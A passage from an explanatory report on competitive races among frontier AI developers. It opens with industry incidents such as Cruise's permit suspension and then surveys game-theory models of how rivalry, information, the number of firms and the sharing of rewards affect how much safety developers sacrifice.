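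The state of Alabama opened an investigation and demanded that OpenAI stop testing until it could show that it had the tests under control, according to The Week (2026). The incident may also have affected OpenAI's plans to go public. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a public offering in 2026 and gave the company's safety work as a reason. But in August the finance chief had told staff to expect the offering in 2027, or possibly sooner depending on growth, so safety may not have changed the date.

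These costs are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Even $15 million is about three hours of its revenue. By early September it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026), and in November investors were still willing to invest in it. The lost weeks of training probably mattered more than the money it paid.

### Cruise and Waymo

Makers of driverless cars can lose much more from an accident. In 2023 two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in the Phoenix area. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and was soon preparing to launch in several other cities.

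On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Regulators said Cruise had not at first shown them the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on the business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

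Waymo kept expanding and now gives more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo has run into trouble despite its caution. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same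 Day* (2026).

Waymo expanded more slowly than Cruise and outlasted it, but the difference in pace may not fully explain the result. Cruise might have survived the accident if it had been open about it, and Waymo had a parent rich enough to pay for more than a decade of slow progress. The comparison does show that regulators can severely penalize a company for rushing when they have a permit to take away. Nobody needs such a permit to train a frontier model in the United States, so Amodei's proposed law would have to give the government the power to block a model.

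Even if AI developers needed permits, it would be harder to punish one for risking a catastrophe than to punish a self-driving car company for unsafe driving. Everyone could see who was hurt in San Francisco and whose car did it, and road injuries are common enough to count. Deaths are rarer, so they are harder to judge by. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so over Waymo's 270 million miles they would have killed about three, which is too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are less deadly. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there are no cases to count.

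A developer that takes a 5% chance of catastrophe will avoid it 19 times out of 20. When it does, its customers and investors see only that its product came out sooner, and they reward it. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no customers or investors left to punish the developer. After a smaller disaster people could still respond, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so beyond a certain point greater harm costs them nothing more. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

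Near misses could partly fill the gap, because the weak monitoring that allowed a small break-in might also allow a much worse one. They help only if people hear about them. A company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason not to look hard for incidents, although what happened to Cruise is a warning against hiding them.

A developer that responds to these pressures will spend money to prevent embarrassing failures but skimp on precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. The July grades fit this pattern. Of the six areas the experts graded, companies did worst in existential safety, which concerns catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival, and none got better than a C-.

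## Why careful developers race anyway

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, two of the leading developers were racing even though they would have preferred that everyone pause.

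The two-developer example is only a rough explanation, because each developer has just two options and knows nothing about its rival. In game theorists' more detailed models, developers choose how careful to be, may know how far ahead they are, and fear a catastrophe to different degrees.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Most later work builds on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds the AI, so the losing teams pose no risk. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance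 of causing one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is the loss it feels when a rival wins safely instead. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Developers A and B in the original example have an enmity of 1, because each gets nothing if the other wins or if there is a disaster.

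Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the leader's safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the leader's lead in capability by choosing a safety level just below s − lead. It would then win, and would expect almost s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − enmity. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

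s − lead ≤ s × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, and it can get 0.3 by staying behind (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.5 and expect a payoff of almost 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

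In this model, even a very cautious leader can be pushed into cutting precautions. If enmity is 1 and the leader starts with full precautions, the runner-up would overtake it by setting its own safety level just under 0.7. The leader would then cut safety a little to get back in front, the runner-up would cut a little more, and this would continue until the runner-up's safety level reached 0 and the leader's reached 0.3.

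More rivals and more information both tend to make this worse. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting safety would change whether it wins, so it cuts less. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. Extra teams make a close race more likely. They reduce the danger only when teams know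 just their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a strong and therefore careful team is then more likely to win.

Lowering enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case where there is any. With full information, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the danger from 42% to 23% for two teams and from 67% to 45% for five.

### Whether it helps to know how close a rival is

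Some of these alarming figures come from the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two teams are level, the lead is 0, so the winner takes no precautions, even if the teams are barely hostile to each other. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, compares this to a cliff, because a tiny cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory and so is always worth making. In a real race, a team that is slightly behind sometimes wins by luck.

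*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a higher score makes a state likelier to win but doesn't guarantee it. A number called decisiveness sets how much likelier. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. At 60, it is almost certain to win, which is close to the 2013 model, where the higher score always wins.

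The earlier conclusion about information needs correcting. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are close and cut safety to win. They may also discover a wide gap, in which case the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little to fear, so both can be careful. If decisiveness is high, the danger from close races matters more, and public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. If it is low, the caution that wide gaps allow matters more, and public knowledge is safer. In the plotted example, which has an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

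The paper illustrates the harm ignorance can do with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4, compared with its own 40. The example fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, and it concerns how many weapons each side had more than how safely it developed them.

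Frontier developers know a good deal about one another. The narrow gaps between them in public rankings would be close to the worst position in the 2013 model. But a slight lead has decided very little so far, so decisiveness is probably low for now. It would rise if developers came to believe that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently. They would then have more reason to worry about rivals' unreleased models, which don't appear in public rankings.

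Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both sides become less careful as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side's own precautions do less to protect it. Allowing for disasters caused by the loser is probably more realistic for AI, since a developer in third place can also lose control of a model.

### How many companies are in the race

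In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a fixed stock of resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in an existential catastrophe.

There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, a firm expects to be worse off even if it wins, but it still races.

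To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner and that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. With a few firms, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. With more firms, the chance rises to 30%, and winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. Every firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival build it expects −0.3 × 300 = −90, so it still tries to win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that since a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

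A company in this position could sincerely warn of catastrophe while building as fast as it can. That behavior doesn't prove that any real company is in this position, because one that only wanted the prize would build just as fast. Dziuda's reasoning is also weaker when there are only a few firms. By the paper's logic, fewer firms means less danger, so a leading developer could noticeably reduce the danger by dropping out of a three-way race.

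Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make doom less likely, because firms use some of the extra chips and staff for safety. With more firms than that, it makes doom more likely. Restricting access to chips could therefore increase the risk of doom in an industry with only a few developers.

In this model, if a firm commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, and its rivals believe it, they have less need for speed and can slow down too. All the firms can end up better off, including the one that made the commitment. This depends on the rivals responding to caution with caution, which B in the original two-developer example would not do.

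Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the danger depends only on the least careful developer. Being more careful than that developer lowers a firm's chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally careless, and the one that most wants to win sets the level of care.

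Under these assumptions, the danger is usually greatest with two developers. When there are more, a little extra haste is less likely to put a developer ahead of all the others, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it.

Polborn's formula also shows that developers can run a large risk of catastrophe even if they fear it much more than they want to win. Suppose each developer considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. If loosening its restrictions by 10% gave a developer a 57% chance of beating a single rival, the chance of catastrophe would be 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five. If the same loosening gave it a 95% chance of beating the rival, the chance of catastrophe would be 42% with two developers and 32% with five. These figures are for the safest equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is totally reckless,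 because none would gain by being careful alone.

Polborn's two results can both be right because they describe different kinds of newcomer. In the 2026 model, a new firm takes a share of the industry's resources, leaving less for the others, while in the 2025 model it takes nothing from them. Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree with the 2026 paper. Because the results depend so much on the assumptions, it would be rash to merge developers or split them up based on these models.

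### When racing stops being the best reply

A developer has no reason to race if it would be nearly as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself. In the two-developer example, A would take precautions whatever B did if B's safe win were worth at least 77 to A, compared with 100 for its own, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.23 or less.

A developer with no goodwill toward its rivals can still have such low enmity, and act as though it liked them, if it fears a catastrophe enough. Suppose it values its own win at 100, a rival's safe win at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Its own win is then 100 better than a rival's win and 1,100 better than a catastrophe, so its enmity is 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

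But fear may not keep a developer careful once its rival has started racing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% whether one developer skips precautions or both do, and that in a catastrophe each developer loses 500 on top of the lost prize. A then expects the following.

| | B is careful | B skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 | 3.5 |
| A skips precautions | 41.5 | 22.5 |

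A's best choice is now to do whatever B does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither developer gains by skipping precautions when the other is careful, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to be careful. But it is also an equilibrium for both to skip precautions, and being careful is A's better choice only if A is at least 69% sure that B will be careful too. Two developers that would both rather be careful can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

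Whether A stays careful depends largely on how much danger the second reckless developer adds. If the danger rose to 10% when both skipped precautions, as in the original example, the same extra loss of 500 would keep A careful even if it were the only careful developer. The tipping point is about 3.5 percentage points of added danger. A frightened developer has good reason to stop if every reckless developer adds its own danger, but may see little point in holding back if one is enough to doom everyone.

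*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the real race is a stag hunt. Its author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that only the first superintelligence matters and that nothing happens if nobody builds one. A side whose rival has stopped should then stop too, provided the chance of doom is greater than

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of doom).

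If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. The formula does not include how bad losing would be, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has stopped.

One reader objected that for someone who expects to die of old age, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead. A leader who thought that way might want to win as much as they feared doom, and the threshold would then be 50%. The post also assumes that a company loses nothing by stopping, whereas a real one would give up the sales it hoped to make with better models. Including those lost sales may not change the kind of game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep profiting from what they have already built, and when the danger is high relative to the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and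 only if its rival does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for the border between the two games. They work at RAND, an American research institute, and their players are two countries. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

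(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > c.

For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 12 and a stag hunt if c is above 12.

Because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, holding back is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, no matter how afraid a country is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning to reach the bleaker conclusion that players may race even though they expect to be worse off for it, because a cost that everyone shares cancels out when a player compares leading with following. But the cost cancels only if somebody is going to race anyway, so a player that compares a race with no race still has to count it.

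Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. The players then care about what they earn before it arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and players earn more in the meantime by holding back. AI companies may meet neither condition, since many of their leaders expect AGI soon and a better model brings in revenue now.

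*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a selfish state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning, before a state would pause. The figures below are for two evenly matched states.

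| Kind of race | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and small leads count for a lot | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes all, but luck matters more | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Loser gets 30% as much as the winner, and small leads count for a lot | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

The race is a stag hunt when the badness of a catastrophe lies between the two figures in a row of the table. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. A state that thinks extinction would be much more than twice as bad as victory would be good should therefore at least be willing to pause if its rival does too, even in the harshest of these races.

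Roussel and colleagues interpret the luck in their model as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so the only uncertainty is about who. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are more worried, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This is decent evidence that more people take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, but weaker evidence of how the leaders of states or companies would weigh one against winning.

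When one side is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races. With a big enough lead in the harshest race in the table, one state would win 88% of the time if both paused. That state would pause, even against a racing rival, once a catastrophe was 1.4 times as bad as winning was good. The laggard would keep racing until a catastrophe was 3.6 times as bad, because it has little chance of winning any other way. People seem to behave similarly in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

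Greater danger does not always make a pause more likely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can pause until safety research catches up with what they have built. When neither is ahead, they pause if they are slightly beyond what is safe but race if they are far beyond it, presumably because a pause would then take too long to make them safe again. If this is right, developers that put off cooperating until the danger is obvious may no longer want to cooperate by then.

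### Racing against a rival that seems reckless

A developer may also race because it thinks its rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* includes a case that can apply even to a developer with no enmity, one that cares only that whoever wins builds a safe AI.

Suppose such a developer has a 10% chance of winning and would then build a safe AI 90% of the time, while its rival would do so only 50% of the time. The chance of a good outcome is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54%. Now suppose the developer cuts precautions until its own AI would be safe only 75% of the time, and this raises its chance of winning to 25%. The chance of a good outcome rises to 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.50 = about 56%, even though the developer's own AI is more dangerous. The post assumes that a developer's chance of winning moves steadily towards 50% as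 it cuts its precautions to its rival's level. A reader who corrected the post's algebra showed that, under this assumption, cutting some precautions improves the chance of a good outcome whenever the developer starts with less than a 25% chance of winning.

This may be the best excuse a careful developer has for racing, but it depends on judging whether rivals are more reckless. Developers are badly placed to judge that, because they know their own safety work in detail and see little of anyone else's. If two developers each wrongly believe that the other is the reckless one, both will cut precautions and the world will be less safe. The argument also doesn't justify racing by a front-runner that already has a good chance of winning.

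Disagreement about the danger could have a similar effect. Most of these models assume that everyone knows how dangerous racing is, but the people building AI estimate the danger very differently. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level of care for everyone. A developer that thought catastrophe unlikely would presumably do the same, so the least worried of the leading developers might determine how fast the rest go.

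The models probably exaggerate how far developers are forced to race. Nearly all assume that safety work slows developers down, but Gan's calculations suggest that a developer could do much more safety research and keep its place in the race by giving up sales instead. Most models also have the players choose only once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and respond. Several are about states, which have no government above them, but companies can ask their governments for rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support such rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

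A race that developers do not want to escape may still be terrible for everyone else. The thresholds above depend only on what the players stand to lose. They leave out the hazard externality, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates separately from the incentive to race. In the original example, outsiders had 1,000 at stake, ten times the prize. A developer that counted the outsiders' loss as its own would be above every threshold in Roussel and colleagues' table, and would pause even if its equally matched rival raced.

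## How the division of the reward sets the speed of the race

If developers hurry because the winner gets a much larger reward than the losers, narrowing that gap should slow them down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan works out how large this effect might be.

In the model, three developers go through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. If all three spend half of their computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

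Going slower gives safety research more time, and in the model a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. But slower developers also spend longer running systems that are already dangerous, which offsets part of the benefit.

A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the rewards of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a valuable business whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize. Suppose each business is worth 100 and the prize is 300, so that the winner gets 400 and each loser gets 100. (Gan sets only the ratio between these amounts.)

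### The price of one more month

Delaying by a month reduces a developer's expected reward by 0.25% because the reward comes a month later, and by another 2.5% because the developer becomes less likely to win. So it will delay only if doing so lowers the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe by at least 2.75 percentage points. For example, a risk of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe.

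When only one of the three developers delays, the danger falls by a third as much as it would if they all did. A month's delay by everyone would therefore have to cut the danger by 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% before any one developer would accept its own part of the delay. Gan's formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
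| r | Monthly discount rate, or what a developer loses by getting its reward a month later | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | How much a head start helps: each month multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1 + κ | 0.075 |
| π (pi) | The prize as a share of everything the three developers could earn | 0.5 (300 out of 600) |

The first part of the formula, Nr, is 0.75%. Of this, 0.25% is ordinary impatience, which a developer would feel even without rivals. The other 0.50% is the hazard externality, which arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month.

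If one rule bound all three developers, they would slow down together and none would lose its place. One of them would win the prize at any speed, so the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. Each would also get the full benefit of everyone's delay. They would then agree to another month if it cut the danger by at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the cut they would require without the rule.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
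|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The model assumes that developers' computing power doubles every six months, so even 0.06% of it eventually amounts to enough chips to finish. For the same reason, halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

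The common rule in the table is the one that would be best for the developers. The model leaves out everyone else, both the people a catastrophe would hurt and the people who would benefit from better AI sooner.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

The share of the problem attributed to the prize depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If each developer first had to take into account all the danger that its own research creates, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

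The order matters because the prize and the externality reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will give up a gain from speed, such as a better chance at the prize, only when the danger is three times as great as would deter a developer that counted all of it.

The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, which takes the risk from 25% to about 10%. Removing it second closes 20%. The average of the two orders is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger part of the problem.

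If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, the developers in the model would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even with no prize to compete for. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are not specifically about a race at full speed. A developer that believed the risk was this low might hurry just as much for its ordinary profits, so sharing the prize would not slow it down very much.

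All these results come from illustrative inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that the model produces this result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for competition alone to make developers race this fast, but it isn't evidence that competition has this effect.

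They could easily have other reasons, such as underestimating the danger or being less patient than the model assumes. The model's discount rate of 0.25% a month is only 3% a year, and investors in risky companies usually want much higher returns. At 15% a year, impatience and the externality would account for 3.75 percentage points of the 8.25% hurdle, leaving 4.5 for the contest.

### Taxing the reward or sharing it

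The formula can be used to work out the effects of different ways of dividing the reward. The table below applies it to a winner who gets 400 and two losers who get 100 each. The payoffs are this report's own calculations, and the risks are Gan's for each value of π.

| | Winner gets | Each loser gets | π | Hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 8.25% | 75% |
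| The public takes half of everything | 200 | 50 | 0.5 | 8.25% | 75% |
| The public takes two thirds of the prize | 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 49% |
| The three developers share half the prize equally | 300 | 150 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 49% |
| The three developers share the whole prize equally | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.75% | 12% |

A levy on the whole reward has no effect on speed. It makes every developer poorer, but winning still pays four times as much as losing, so each has as much reason to hurry as before. A levy on the prize alone leaves the winner with the same 200, but winning then pays only twice as much as losing, and the risk falls to 49%. This reduction is nearly as large as the developers could achieve with a common rule limited to a 12-month delay.

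*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) comes to similar conclusions about a windfall clause, a developer's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Its race model includes enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' measure of how much a team minds losing. Scaling the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor changes nobody's behaviour, but narrowing the gap between them works like reducing enmity, so the winner can be safer.

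Taxing only the prize would be hard, because nobody can observe what the winner would have earned if it had lost. A tax on profits above a high threshold might come close, since the winner would pay most of it.

A levy on the whole reward could still slow developers that have something to lose besides money. In the original two-developer example, a developer would be careful only if it counted a catastrophe as a further loss of more than 330. If the public took half the winnings, the developer would gain only half as much by skipping precautions, so a further loss of more than 165 would be enough. People who run AI companies and don't want to die should care less about winning, compared with surviving, if they would earn less from it.

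### How equal the shares must be

In the two-developer example, the loser gets nothing, so taxing the prize is the same as taxing the whole reward and has no effect on a developer that cares only about the money. Slowing the race would require the winner to give part of its reward to the loser.

Suppose the winner keeps w out of 100 and the loser gets the rest. If both developers are careful, each still expects 50. If only A skips precautions, it expects

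0.95 × [0.7w + 0.3(100 − w)] = 28.5 + 0.38w.

If A alone skips precautions, it expects more than 50 unless w is below about 57. The threshold is the same if B has already skipped them. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if the winner keeps no more than about 57 and the loser gets at least 43. Even with a split of 70 to 30, A would expect 55 by skipping precautions alone.

Much less sharing is enough to slow the developers in Gan's model, because they can choose any speed and so slow down a little when the prize shrinks a little. In the two-developer example, each must either take precautions or skip them, so sharing has no effect until it reaches the threshold. Real developers can make small adjustments to how long they test a model, but a decision to delay a major training run may be closer to all or nothing.

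Even equal shares give each developer only a weak reason to be careful. If each gets 50 whoever wins, a developer that is the only one to skip precautions lowers its own expected reward from 50 to 47.5. A precaution that cost the developer more than 2.5 would not be worthwhile for it. Outsiders, who have 1,000 at stake, would lose an expected 50 if the developer skipped the precaution, but sharing the reward among developers gives them no reason to count this loss.

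A calculation from another model suggests that equal sharing could nevertheless help a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that advance their technology step by step. Each step is more dangerous than the last, and each firm can see at once if the other stops. With the numbers from one of their plots, a firm that is one step ahead gets 73% of the market. Their formula implies that the firms can go on for about 3.5 steps, by which point the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%. If they split the market evenly no matter who is ahead, they stop after about one step, with a 22% chance of disaster. They still advance that far because a better product earns more even when the market is evenly split.

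### The suicide region

A developer that expects to lose by deploying AGI might still deploy it if it expects to lose more by letting a rival go first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy AGI pays for deployment, but an unsafe AI harms both equally. As an invented example, suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe.

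If the winner takes everything, going first is better than going second once 0.8 times the value of AGI exceeds the cost of 10, which means a value above 12.5. The catastrophe's loss of 200 doesn't affect this comparison because the model assumes that somebody will deploy AGI anyway. But for deployment to be worthwhile in itself, 0.8 times the value must cover both the cost of 10 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 200 = 40, which requires a value of 62.5. The suicide region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would extend to 112.5.

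Sharing the reward makes going first less attractive. If the second player gets 30% of the value, a player has no reason to rush until AGI is worth about 31. If the second player gets 44%, the suicide region disappears, because the players rush only when AGI is worth at least 112.5, the value at which its benefits cover the expected harm to both. With equal shares, neither player gains by going first, since both receive the same amount and only the first pays the cost.

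Tan thinks it would be better to share too much of the reward than too little, because the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, while ruin may be neither. But some losses from delay are permanent, such as the deaths of people whom AI could have cured.

Sharing the reward could also make it safer for rivals to monitor each other. A player that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to deploy AGI. A guaranteed share of the reward would give it less reason to rush.

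But sharing the reward does not stop a developer that races because it distrusts its rival's safety work. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It believes going first reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 to it. That is twice the cost of deployment, so it would want to go first even if the players shared the reward equally.

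### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share some of its technology and keep the prize. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain between two states trying to reach a breakthrough called transformative AI. The laggard gives up research on the most powerful AI, and the leader gives it less advanced technology in return. Research produces useful discoveries along the way, but it can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

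Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and they race. Both gain from the deal, because the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it. Accidents are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

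Whether the bargain works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader has too little to fear to share its technology. Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, no gap works in this example, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share its technology to avoid one.

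If the leader pays the laggard one large sum to stop racing, the laggard could take the money and go back to racing unless somebody can enforce the contract. Regular payments have a different problem. The laggard falls further behind while it isn't researching, and eventually the leader no longer needs to pay. Expecting this, the laggard will want to start racing before the payments stop. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, so they may never make a deal. Sharing technology instead of paying cash avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

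The two sides don't always need to be able to check on each other. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, as long as the breakthrough is far off or accidents are damaging enough. A deal can sometimes also survive if the leader can hide its discoveries, but the leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule. The deal may collapse if the leader has a run of bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

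A real example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that could have built their own weapons insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not building them, and the final treaty promised it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

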